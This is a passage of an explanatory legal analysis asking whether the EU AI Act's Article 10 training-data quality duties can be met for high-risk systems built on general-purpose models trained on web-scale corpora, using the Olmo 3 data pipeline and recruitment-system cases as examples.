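# Can Legal Duties on Training Data Quality Be Met for General-Purpose AI Models?

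## The legal duty and how web-scale training data are made

Training data are the examples from which an AI system learns. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets quality requirements for them. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements suit a well-defined data set. A bank that trains a credit-scoring program on its own past loans, for example, can count the records, check them against its files and compare those borrowers with the people likely to apply next year.

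The makers of many AI products now start with a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and go into many products, and adapt it. The model's developer will typically have trained it on trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web. Nobody has read all that text, and it wasn't collected for lending, hiring or any other single use. Can anyone using data like these meet a duty written for the bank's loan records?

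### What Article 10 requires

The AI Act sorts AI by risk, and Article 10 applies to systems it classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. If such a system involves training a model, the provider must develop it on training, validation and testing data sets that meet the article's criteria. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish these data sets by use. Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers that learning adjusts, and validation data to tune the learning process. Testing data provide an independent check of performance before the system goes on the market.

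Suppose a firm sells CV-sorting software to hospitals in Portugal and trains it on 40,000 past job applications. Paragraph 2 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the firm to manage its data in ways "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system, and lists eight matters to cover. The firm must address its design choices, the origin of the applications (and the purpose for which applicants first gave their personal details), and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. It must state its assumptions about what the data measure, for instance that a past decision to hire someone marks a good candidate, and assess whether it has enough suitable data. It must examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act against any it finds. It must also identify any gaps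 that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

Under the quality criteria in paragraph 3, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. The duty is strictest for relevance, which has no qualifier, and weakest for errors and completeness, where legislators added "to the best extent possible" to a stricter draft. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these criteria with each data set separately or with several in combination, which could matter a good deal to a firm that adds a small, carefully prepared data set to someone else's enormous one.

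Under paragraph 4, data sets must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. If the firm had trained on American résumés, it would have to allow for the different qualifications and careers of Portuguese nurses.

These paragraphs depend heavily on the phrase "intended purpose". Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The hospital firm can state its purpose in a sentence and check its 40,000 applications against it, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable statement to check its data against.

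Legislators amended Article 10 in July 2026 but did not change paragraphs 2, 3 and 4. They adjusted the cross-references in paragraphs 1 and 6. Under paragraph 6, if a high-risk system involves no training, only its testing data has to meet the criteria. Legislators also moved the old paragraph 5 into a new Article 4a. The old paragraph let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and of models, and states that it does not oblige them to look for bias.

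### Systems and models

Article 10 is in Chapter III of the Act, which governs high-risk systems. General-purpose models have their own rules in Chapter V. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. Developers usually train such models by self-supervision, where the model learns from the text itself, without human labels.

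A model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added, as the European Commission explains by quoting recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Legislators wanted the notion of a general-purpose model "set apart from the notion of AI systems" for legal certainty (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 97*). They only partly succeeded, because Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of "AI model" but never defines "AI model" itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same weakness across governance frameworks, which offer few definitions of a model and often derive them from definitions of a system. It argues that this causes practical trouble once a law gives model providers and system providers different obligations.

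The Act therefore distinguishes two roles. The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. The downstream provider integrates a model into an AI system and is responsible for that system. One company can be both, since the definition of a downstream provider covers firms that build on their own models. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the Chapter V rules continue to apply after integration. These rules concern copyright and documentation, including a template for describing the training data, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, mentions on its *General-purpose AI models* page. They contain no equivalent of the quality criteria in Article 10(3).

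### When the duties apply

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 10. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. This amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the first of those dates. Its recitals explain that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. The European Parliament had approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its *AI Act* (2026) press release presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

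The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the new dates. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The rules will not apply to a system already on the market by its date unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

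The Chapter V duties on general-purpose models have already applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The European Commission notes that models on the market before August 2025 come under the Act from 2 August 2027. So the law will have regulated documents about web-scale data for more than two years before any rule on data quality takes effect.

### From a web page to a model

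Most developers of leading models publish little about how they assemble a corpus, the collection of documents on which a model trains. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made a family of language models and releases the data and code for every stage. The sizes in the table come from this paper and are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

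| Stage | What remains or goes in |
|---|---|
| Web snapshots from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion documents |
| After rule-based filtering and language identification | 38.8 billion documents |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion documents |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion documents |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents (8.14 trillion tokens) |
| Web text in the pretraining mix | 4.51 trillion tokens |
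| Whole pretraining mix, with papers, code and other sources | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining mix | 100 billion tokens |

To see what happens at each stage, imagine a page of advice on writing a CV, on the website of a town library.

**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes large snapshots made this way. The Olmo team started from 104 of them, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, so their starting data could easily contain many copies of the library's page.

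**Text extraction.** The saved file mixes the advice with layout code, menus and footers. A tool called Resiliparse removes the code and keeps the readable text, though some menu text often remains.

**Filtering and language identification.** Filtering means removing documents by rule or by automatic classifier before training. The team first removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long or repetitive, or that had too many symbols or common spam phrases. A small classifier then predicted each page's language, and the team kept only English, so a Portuguese version of the library's advice would be removed. Together with some sentence-level rules, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

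**Deduplication.** Exact copies can be found by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each text, since identical texts have identical hashes. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were copies of this kind. Near-copies, such as the same advice under another library's header, need a looser comparison. The standard measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short overlapping sequences of text that two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. MinHash estimates this from compact signatures, which avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. The Olmo team ran MinHash separately on 32 portions of the corpus and kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster, so near-copies in different portions could both survive.

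The last round of deduplication looks for passages repeated across otherwise different documents. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese and English model, describes a drop-down menu listing the months of the year that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and was revealed only by exact matching of passages. Ettinger and colleagues cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A list of the twelve months alone takes fewer than a hundred bytes, so that threshold would miss it.

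The remaining 9.7 billion documents are under 4% of the starting number. A person glancing at one every second, day and night, would need about 300 years to get through them.

**Quality scoring.** Next, one classifier sorts the documents into 24 topics and another gives each a quality score. The developers trained the scoring classifier to tell two sets of text apart. The good set held instruction data, explanations from an online question forum and conversations with chatbots, and the bad set was a sample of ordinary web text. The library's page scores well if it resembles the good set. The score does not directly account for whether the page's advice is correct or relevant to any particular use.

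**Mixing.** The developers then decided how much of each topic and source to include. They trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different proportions of the data and measured how well each did on a set of test tasks. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to predict how untried proportions would perform. The winning mix contained a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. It improved the average result but slightly worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. Within each topic, the best-scoring text could appear up to seven times, while low-scoring text could be left out. The model might therefore train on the library's page several times or never, depending on the page's score and how much its topic helps with the tests.

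The final mix is 76% web text, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

Other developers follow much the same steps but vary their order and emphasis. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus that began with 184.9 billion raw documents from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of web addresses reduced that to 39.1 billion before further selection. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports keeping both English and Chinese documents and using language models to score each one on several measures, including factual accuracy. That measure is closer to the wording of Article 10, though the scores reflect a model's judgment of accuracy.

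**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model its grasp of language and much of its knowledge. Pretraining used more than 90% of the computation for the Olmo base models. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of that text was synthetic, meaning that AI models or programs had written or rewritten it. The developers then trained the models to handle long documents, using another 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size.

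**Post-training.** After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training uses smaller, chosen data sets or feedback to shape how it responds to users. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then showed it pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward for a good result.

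The hospital firm could take the finished model, train it further on its 40,000 applications and sell the result as a high-risk AI system. As the downstream provider, it would know its own applications well but would have had no part in choosing the 5.93 trillion tokens. Lawyers disagree about whether its duty under Article 10 covers those tokens.

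## Whether the duty reaches pretraining data at all

Suppose the hospital firm asks a pessimistic lawyer whether it can comply with Article 10. The lawyer might argue that it cannot:

1. Anyone who builds a system on a general-purpose model develops it on that model's pretraining data.
2. Those data must meet the quality criteria in view of the system's intended purpose.
3. The downstream provider can neither inspect those data nor change them.
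4. Therefore the downstream provider cannot comply.

The last step needs further support, because a corpus could in principle meet the criteria without the firm knowing it. The European Commission's FAQ notes that a provider must be able to demonstrate conformity when an authority reasonably asks. Paragraph 2 also requires work, such as examining the data for bias, that nobody can do on text they have never seen. If the premises hold, the firm cannot lawfully sell its CV sorter, and neither can almost anyone else who builds a high-risk system on a licensed model. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, since they wrote a chapter on general-purpose models and expected other companies to build on them. That is a good reason to doubt at least one premise, but it doesn't identify which one.

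### Which data count

Under paragraph 1, providers must develop high-risk systems that involve trained models "on the basis of" data sets that meet the criteria. The paragraph does not specify who must have done the training, so it can be read in three ways.

On the *whole-chain reading*, Article 10 covers every data set that shaped the system, including the model's pretraining corpus. The wording supports this fairly well, because the Act defines training data as the data used to fit a model's parameters, and pretraining set most of the parameters in the finished CV sorter. The article's purpose also supports it, since a nurse whose application the system wrongly rejects has little reason to care which company's data caused the mistake. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, link the choice of training data directly to the spread of bias, and they treat every output of a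 customised model as the joint product of its developer and its customiser.

The closest thing to official support for applying the duty to pretraining data is a short, non-binding summary that the European Commission prints above the text of Article 10. According to the summary, the requirements apply to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems", even systems that involve no training. This is weak evidence, because the sentence looks more like a loose paraphrase of paragraph 6 than a considered view on pretraining, and it leaves open whether a system "uses" a corpus that another company trained on two years earlier.

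The whole-chain reading also has no clear limit. If Article 10 covers all the data behind a system, it is unclear whether it also covers the data used to train the AI models that wrote the synthetic text in Olmo's midtraining mix. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, raises the same question. Article 10 has no cut-off like the one the Commission adopted when it set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. The Commission counts the compute that a developer uses to generate non-public synthetic data, but not the compute that trained the generating model.

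On the *own-data reading*, the article covers only the data that the downstream provider uses for training, validation or testing. This fits the way the Act divides responsibilities between companies. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that division by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control matters most here. Model developers control how they select their training data, so they should answer for that selection, while the companies that build on a model control its use in a particular setting. But Teichmann is describing the Act as a whole, not interpreting Article 10, and it is hard to find anyone who defends the own-data reading by name. The reading's main weakness is that paragraph 1 does not contain the word "own", so a court would have to supply it. The reading also leaves the pretraining corpus without any quality duty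 whenever one company makes the model and another makes the system.

The *testing-only reading* relies on paragraph 6 of Article 10, which limits the duty to testing data for systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". On this view, a firm that licenses a finished model and trains nothing would be responsible only for the data it uses to test the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) seems to adopt this reading. Its compliance checklist restates paragraphs 2 to 4 but replaces the Act's "training, validation and testing" data with testing data alone. The checklist gives no argument for the change, though paragraph 6 is the natural basis for it.

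Paragraph 6 fits such a firm awkwardly, because a CV sorter with a language model inside it uses a technique that involves training, even if someone else did the training. The Commission's FAQ distinguishes machine learning from logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which human experts write the rules, and paragraph 6 describes the second kind of system much more naturally. To apply paragraph 6 to the firm, one has to read its opening words, "For the development of", as referring to the work that this particular provider does. That reading is possible, but paragraph 1 uses nearly the same phrase about training techniques, and there the phrase clearly describes the system.

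The own-data and testing-only readings are compatible, since a provider that trains nothing has only testing data of its own. Combining the testing-only and whole-chain readings gives a stranger result. A firm that only wrote prompts for a licensed model would be responsible for just its test set, but if it then trained the model on a few thousand Portuguese applications, it would also be responsible for several trillion words of pretraining data. It would be legally safer leaving out local data that might make its product fairer. The own-data reading, with the testing-only reading as a special case, therefore seems the most workable, even though the whole-chain reading fits the literal wording better.

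The Commission has not settled whether the duty reaches pretraining data. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines for high-risk AI, but these help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Bird & Bird's *The Commission's Draft High-Risk AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* describes three documents, one on general principles and one on each of the two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. The obvious place for an answer would be a separate set of guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which is on the Commission's list of planned guidance, reprinted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. They were still in preparation in June 2026, when Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) set out questions for them to address.

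### Relevance to a purpose that came later

If the duty covers pretraining data, those data must be relevant to a purpose that nobody had in mind when a crawler copied the pages.

The timing does not by itself prevent the data from being relevant, because Article 10 ties relevance to the system's purpose, not to the reason the data were first collected. Paragraph 2 requires providers to record why personal data were originally collected, and there would be little need for this if legislators expected that purpose always to match the system's. Even the bank's loan records, the easy case for Article 10, were first kept to track repayments.

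Relevance is harder to define. In a table of job applicants, it can be judged column by column. Punzi and colleagues ask whether every attribute in the test data bears directly on the job, and they give university prestige as an example of one that may really measure an applicant's economic background. Web text has no columns, so one could judge each document instead, but then most of a web corpus, including recipes, football reports and physics papers, would be irrelevant to a system that sorts nurses' CVs. Because the word "relevant" is unqualified, even a modest share of such pages might put the provider in breach.

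It is more plausible to judge the corpus as a whole by what it contributes to the finished system. To read a Portuguese nurse's CV, a model needs Portuguese, some information about hospitals and qualifications, and the ability to recognise that running a night shift involves supervising people. It learns these things from an enormous variety of text, very little of it about recruitment, and the football reports may well help. A developer could measure how relevant each kind of text is. The Olmo team in effect did this for a set of test tasks, using experiments with tiny models. A developer could add a recruitment task to that set, but could not add one for every product its customers might build.

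The drawback is that if variety in general improves a model, almost any text counts as relevant, and "relevant", the strictest word in paragraph 3, would exclude hardly anything. It might still rule out extreme mismatches, such as using an English-only corpus like Olmo's for a system that sorts Portuguese applications, though one could equally call this a failure of representativeness.

All of this assumes that someone has stated a purpose. Schnurr describes a company that connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Under Article 25(1)(c), that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system solely because it has changed the purpose, even if it makes no technical change to the model. The company can write down the new purpose in this case. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company also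 becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and people in the HR department start using it to summarise and compare CVs. An AI agent that takes on such tasks by itself is an even harder case, because no operator chose the purpose against which to judge the data.

The rule that several data sets may meet the criteria in combination helps a firm with a clear purpose. The hospital firm could argue that the corpus supplies the language and general knowledge, while its 40,000 applications cover the hospitals, jobs and people. Article 10 does not specify whether to weigh the applications by their volume or by their effect on the system's behaviour. At about 800 tokens each, they come to 32 million tokens, or roughly five parts per million of Olmo's pretraining mix, but their effect could be large because the model trains on them last and they match its task exactly.

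The combination rule also suits some criteria better than others. New data can fill a gap in coverage, but they cannot remove errors or prejudices from pages already in the corpus, even if later training makes them less likely to affect the output. Judging a combination also requires knowing what is in both parts.

### What a downstream provider can find out

Model providers must keep technical documentation under Article 53, and the Act has separate lists for separate readers. Annex XI sets out what the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. National authorities can obtain this information through the AI Office when they need it for their supervision. Annex XII sets out what downstream providers receive, and Punzi and colleagues describe it as a strict subset of Annex XI. The differences that matter most for Article 10 are these:

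| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Curation methods | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points, their scope and main characteristics | Yes | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices, and assumptions made | Yes | No |

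The last four rows overlap heavily with what Article 10(2) requires a provider to cover in its own data management, including suitability, bias, design choices and assumptions. An authority that inspects the hospital firm could therefore hold a description of the corpus that the firm has never seen. Neither annex gives anyone access to the data itself. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Model Documentation Form in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models divides the information in largely the same way.

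However, Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires model providers to give system builders information that will help them comply with their own obligations, which makes the lawyer's argument partly circular. If Article 10 covers the corpus, the model provider arguably owes the firm the information about it that the firm needs to comply, and otherwise the firm doesn't need that information. A firm therefore cannot claim that compliance is impossible just because the list in Annex XII is short.

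Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component, such as a model, to make a written agreement on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The hospital firm could use such an agreement to ask for the proportion of Portuguese text in the corpus, the results of the developer's bias tests or a way to search the data.

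It probably would not get them. Punzi and colleagues point out that model developers hold the expertise, the data and the bargaining power, and can invoke trade secrets. A developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate with one small firm. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which could strengthen the weaker party's position, but as of November 2026 it had not done so. The supplier of a general-purpose system can also clearly rule out high-risk uses, in which case Article 25(2) releases it from the duty to give documentation to a customer who converts the system to such a use. An agreement also cannot change the data on which the developer has already trained.

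The firm has some choice of model, and a few models have open pretraining data. Anyone can download Olmo's corpus and search it for Portuguese nursing qualifications or read a sample. Downstream providers cannot inspect the data behind the closed models that dominate the market, because their developers choose not to release it. They generally cannot change the data behind either kind of model, because that would take a new pretraining run. But a firm might still address shortcomings in the data, as paragraph 2 requires, by adding its own data or switching to a better-suited model.

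The lawyer's conclusion thus holds only if the whole-chain reading is correct and the firm has built on a model whose developer will disclose no more than the minimum. Many real products are built on such models, so the worry is serious.

### A bank's recruitment system

Punzi and colleagues worked through a case of this kind with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They examined a simplified recruitment system built on another company's language model, which the bank uses without further training. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numerical representations it can compare, scores each applicant against the job and produces a ranked shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

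The team broke Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 requirements, then wrote 488 questions to help a provider collect evidence for each requirement. The questions on data governance concern the test data, meaning the CVs, job descriptions and expected scores the bank uses to check the system before deployment. To answer them, the bank would have to do roughly the following.

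The bank would explain where the test CVs came from, which languages they cover and how it chose the correct answers. It would state its assumptions, such as that a degree from one country equals a similar degree from another, or that the people it hired in the past were good choices. It would check that the sample is large enough to give reliable results for each group of applicants, not only overall. It would compare the mix of people in the test data with the mix it expects to apply, and look for details such as postcodes and career gaps that could indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. It would also say whether it considered a system that it could train on its own data, and why it decided against this.

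A bank can answer all of these without knowing anything about the pretraining corpus. The corpus is relevant indirectly, to the question of whether the tests are good enough to reveal biases that originate in upstream data. As evidence, the team suggests experiments on the model's behaviour. The bank could submit CVs that differ only in the applicant's profile and compare the scores, or remove one attribute at a time and see what changes. If the model has learned from the web that nurses are women, these experiments have a fair chance of revealing it. Other biases may appear only with a combination of features that nobody thinks to test.

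If the bank uses a general-purpose model to extract information from the test CVs, any mistakes the model makes become part of the test and are easy to miss. Suppose the model fails to recognise a Portuguese nursing qualification and leaves it out. The test record then shows an unqualified applicant, so the system's low score looks correct. Punzi and colleagues include questions on this problem, asking what the supplier has disclosed about how its model transforms data and whether the bank has checked for errors and distortions. For these questions the bank again depends on the supplier, even though Article 10 covers only the bank's own test set.

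The exercise shows that a bank would have plenty to do under the testing-only reading. It does not show that this work would be enough to protect applicants, and the team has not yet tried its questions with companies that run such systems. The team cautiously concludes that whether the bank can demonstrate compliance depends on information that the Act only partly guarantees.

### Fine-tuning, and companies that make both model and system

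Unlike the bank, the hospital firm plans to fine-tune its model, which means continuing the training on its own smaller data set. Its 40,000 applications would then be training data under all three readings, and Article 10 would apply to them in full. The firm could not rely on the testing-only reading, because it would plainly have trained a model. It would also be responsible for the original corpus under the whole-chain reading, but not under the own-data reading.

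Fine-tuning could also make the firm a model provider under Chapter V. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not address who is responsible for compliance after a modification. The Commission's guidelines do address this, and treat a modifier as a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for models that pose systemic risk.

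Few firms will come close to the threshold. For a model pretrained on Olmo's 5.93 trillion tokens, a third of the compute corresponds to nearly 2 trillion tokens, if each token takes the same compute to train on, which is about 60,000 times the firm's 32 million. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a firm that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. So under Chapter V, nobody has to account for a corpus that another company used. This gives some support for applying the own-data reading to Article 10, although the two chapters serve different purposes and the Commission has not drawn the parallel.

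Some customisation involves no training. Hacker and Holweg list lighter forms, including careful prompting, changes to settings, and retrieval, in which the system looks up documents from a chosen collection and uses them in its answer. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals. The manuals aren't used to fit the model's parameters, so they don't seem to be training data on any reading of Article 10, even though their poor quality directly causes the harm.

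Hacker and Holweg also suggest a way to divide responsibility without examining the training corpus. The model's developer would test the base model on standard tasks and keep a copy of it. The customiser would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. If the adapted model treats older nurses unfairly, the companies can run the same applications through the base model to see whether the problem was already there. The comparison would show which company to turn to, but not which pages in the corpus were responsible.

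The lawyer's argument looks much weaker for a company that sells a CV sorter built on its own model. A company that integrates its model into a system it markets usually also places the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It then has to comply with Chapter V for the model and Chapter III for the high-risk system. The own-data reading doesn't exempt the pretraining corpus, because the company used that data itself. It can inspect the corpus and change it before the next model. The only question left is whether web text can meet the quality criteria for sorting CVs.

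Two companies might sell identical CV sorters based on the same model, which one of them trained and the other licensed. On the own-data reading, only the company that trained the model must show that the corpus meets the criteria, although applicants face the same risk from both products. Teichmann's principle of control offers a justification, since only that company can improve the corpus. But the rule would also give model developers a reason to stay out of high-risk products and leave them to customers who know less about the data.

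### The duty that Parliament proposed for models

Legislators could have avoided much of this by regulating the model's training data directly, and the European Parliament tried to. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament added one later. Parliament's June 2023 version, Article 28b, would have required providers of what it called foundation models to use only data sets subject to appropriate data governance. Providers would have had to examine whether their sources were suitable, look for possible biases and take steps to mitigate them.

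Article 28b would have placed the duty on the company that trained the model, so there would have been no question about whose data counted. Its data clause did not mention an intended purpose or require the data to be relevant, representative, complete or free of errors. A provider could have complied by examining its sources properly, even if imperfections remained. This duty was weaker than the one in Article 10 but much better suited to text from the web.

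Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten model providers against Parliament's text. The Stanford team chose 12 requirements they could assess from public information, including those on data sources, data governance and copyrighted data, and gave each provider up to four points on each. Out of 48 points, the open model BLOOM scored 36, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous scored 5. These grades depend heavily on what the companies had published, so a developer that examined its data thoroughly but published nothing about it would have scored badly.

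Negotiators dropped Article 28b during the talks with national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured codes of conduct, amid concern that strict rules would hold back European developers. The compromise of December 2023 still included binding rules. For most models these concern documentation and copyright, and only providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The negotiators met in private, so any explanation of why they dropped the data governance clause in particular is partly guesswork.

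Some readers still find such a duty in the final Act. Teichmann writes that Article 53 requires model providers to implement appropriate data governance measures. The Commission's list of duties under that article includes technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content and, for companies outside the EU, an authorised representative, but no data governance measures. The closest remnant of Parliament's clause is the line in Annex XI about measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases. Model providers must describe those measures to the AI Office on request, but Article 53 sets no standard the measures must meet.

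## What "to the best extent possible" demands

A company that trains its own model and builds a CV sorter on it is responsible for the training corpus. Article 10(3) requires its data to be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. No web corpus is free of errors, so whether the company can comply depends largely on how far that phrase relaxes the requirement.

### How the wording changed

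The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) required data sets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without qualifying any of the four requirements. It did not contain the words "to the best extent possible".

National governments then negotiated the draft in the Council, and 18 of them sent written comments on its first 29 articles. The Slovenian presidency, which led the talks, ran out of time before it reached Article 10, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The French presidency rewrote the article in January 2022. Its version, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), puts "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and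 complete" because, according to an accompanying note, data sets "can never be completely free of errors".

Parliament chose different wording in the amendments it adopted in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies by the law firm Baker Botts, quotes part of the new paragraph, which put "sufficiently" before "representative" and replaced "free of errors" with "appropriately vetted for errors".

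| Version | On representativeness | On errors |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" |
| Council presidency, January 2022 | "representative" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |

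The final text therefore contains one softening phrase from each institution. Parliament dropped "vetted" in March 2024, when it adopted the negotiated law in place of its own amendments (Council of the European Union, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2024).

The final paragraph also has the words "in view of the intended purpose", which the French redraft lacked. These words are awkward to apply to general-purpose AI, and governments saw the difficulty early. The Council of the European Union's draft of November 2021 included an article that treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, and selling one would not have triggered any of the Act's requirements. Negotiators later replaced that article with separate rules for models, but a provider still needs some purpose in mind before it can say whether its data are complete.

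### The case against an unqualified rule

In its note, the French presidency conceded the most basic objection to the 2021 wording, that flawless data do not exist. Among 40,000 job applications there will be mistyped dates, exaggerated duties and a few applicants filed under the wrong hospital. Under an unqualified rule, a single wrong date would put the provider in breach. Every provider would then be in breach, and an authority could pursue whichever one it liked.

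Some errors are also useful. Applicants misspell things, so a CV sorter trained only on corrected text may do worse on the CVs it actually receives. Developers sometimes train models on deliberately misleading inputs to make them more resistant to such inputs. The European Parliament's version of Article 15 listed these "adversarial examples" among the attacks that providers must address. Privacy can require inaccuracy too. When providers use sensitive data to detect bias, the Act calls for safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which may replace a real name with an invented one. The Council of the European Union acknowledged in a note that the Act's requirements could conflict, for instance accuracy with robustness or privacy with fairness, and that providers might have to make trade-offs.

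Correcting errors also tends to cost more as the work goes on. The first errors in a data set are usually easy to find, because a program can flag impossible values such as a birth date in the future. Later ones need a person to check them, for example by telephoning a former employer, and the benefit of correcting one more record may be tiny.

A defender of the original wording has some good answers to these objections. The 2021 rule was not quite as absolute as it looked, because Article 8 told providers to take the system's purpose and its risk management into account when complying. One could therefore read the rule as a duty to take reasonable care over errors that matter for the system's purpose, so a misspelling that the provider keeps deliberately would not be a breach. Correcting errors costs the provider money, but leaving them in harms other people, such as the nurse who loses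 an interview because of a wrong date. A strict starting point also makes the provider explain the errors it has left in, whereas under a softer rule the nurse may have to argue that the provider could have done better, which is hard for someone who has never seen the data.

These answers work fairly well for the hospital's applications. They work much less well for trillions of words from the web, because no provider could list the errors it had left in, let alone explain them. Article 10 needed some kind of qualifier if it was going to cover such data.

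### Which criteria the qualifier covers

"To the best extent possible" comes after "relevant" and "sufficiently representative", so it doesn't soften either of them. The better view is that it softens both "free of errors" and "complete", though "complete" is less certain. The French presidency's note mentioned only errors, so a strict reader could argue that governments meant to relax that criterion alone. But in the adopted article, as euaiact.com reproduces it, the list ends with the pair "free of errors and complete", and a comma separates that pair from the qualifier, which suggests that the qualifier applies to both. The matching recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, has no comma there, which makes it slightly easier to attach the qualifier to "free of errors" alone. That is still a weak basis for an absolute duty of completeness, especially as nobody can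 list everything that a data set lacks.

Data are "sufficiently" representative once they are good enough for the purpose, and the provider can stop there. "To the best extent possible" allows some imperfection but sets no obvious stopping point, so the criterion it qualifies is in one respect the most demanding, even though legislators softened it most. A CV sorter may work perfectly well with one wrong date in every 10,000, but on a literal reading the provider must keep looking if it could find that date. The reference to the intended purpose limits this duty a little, since a wrong score in a football report hardly matters for sorting nurses' CVs.

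### Result or effort

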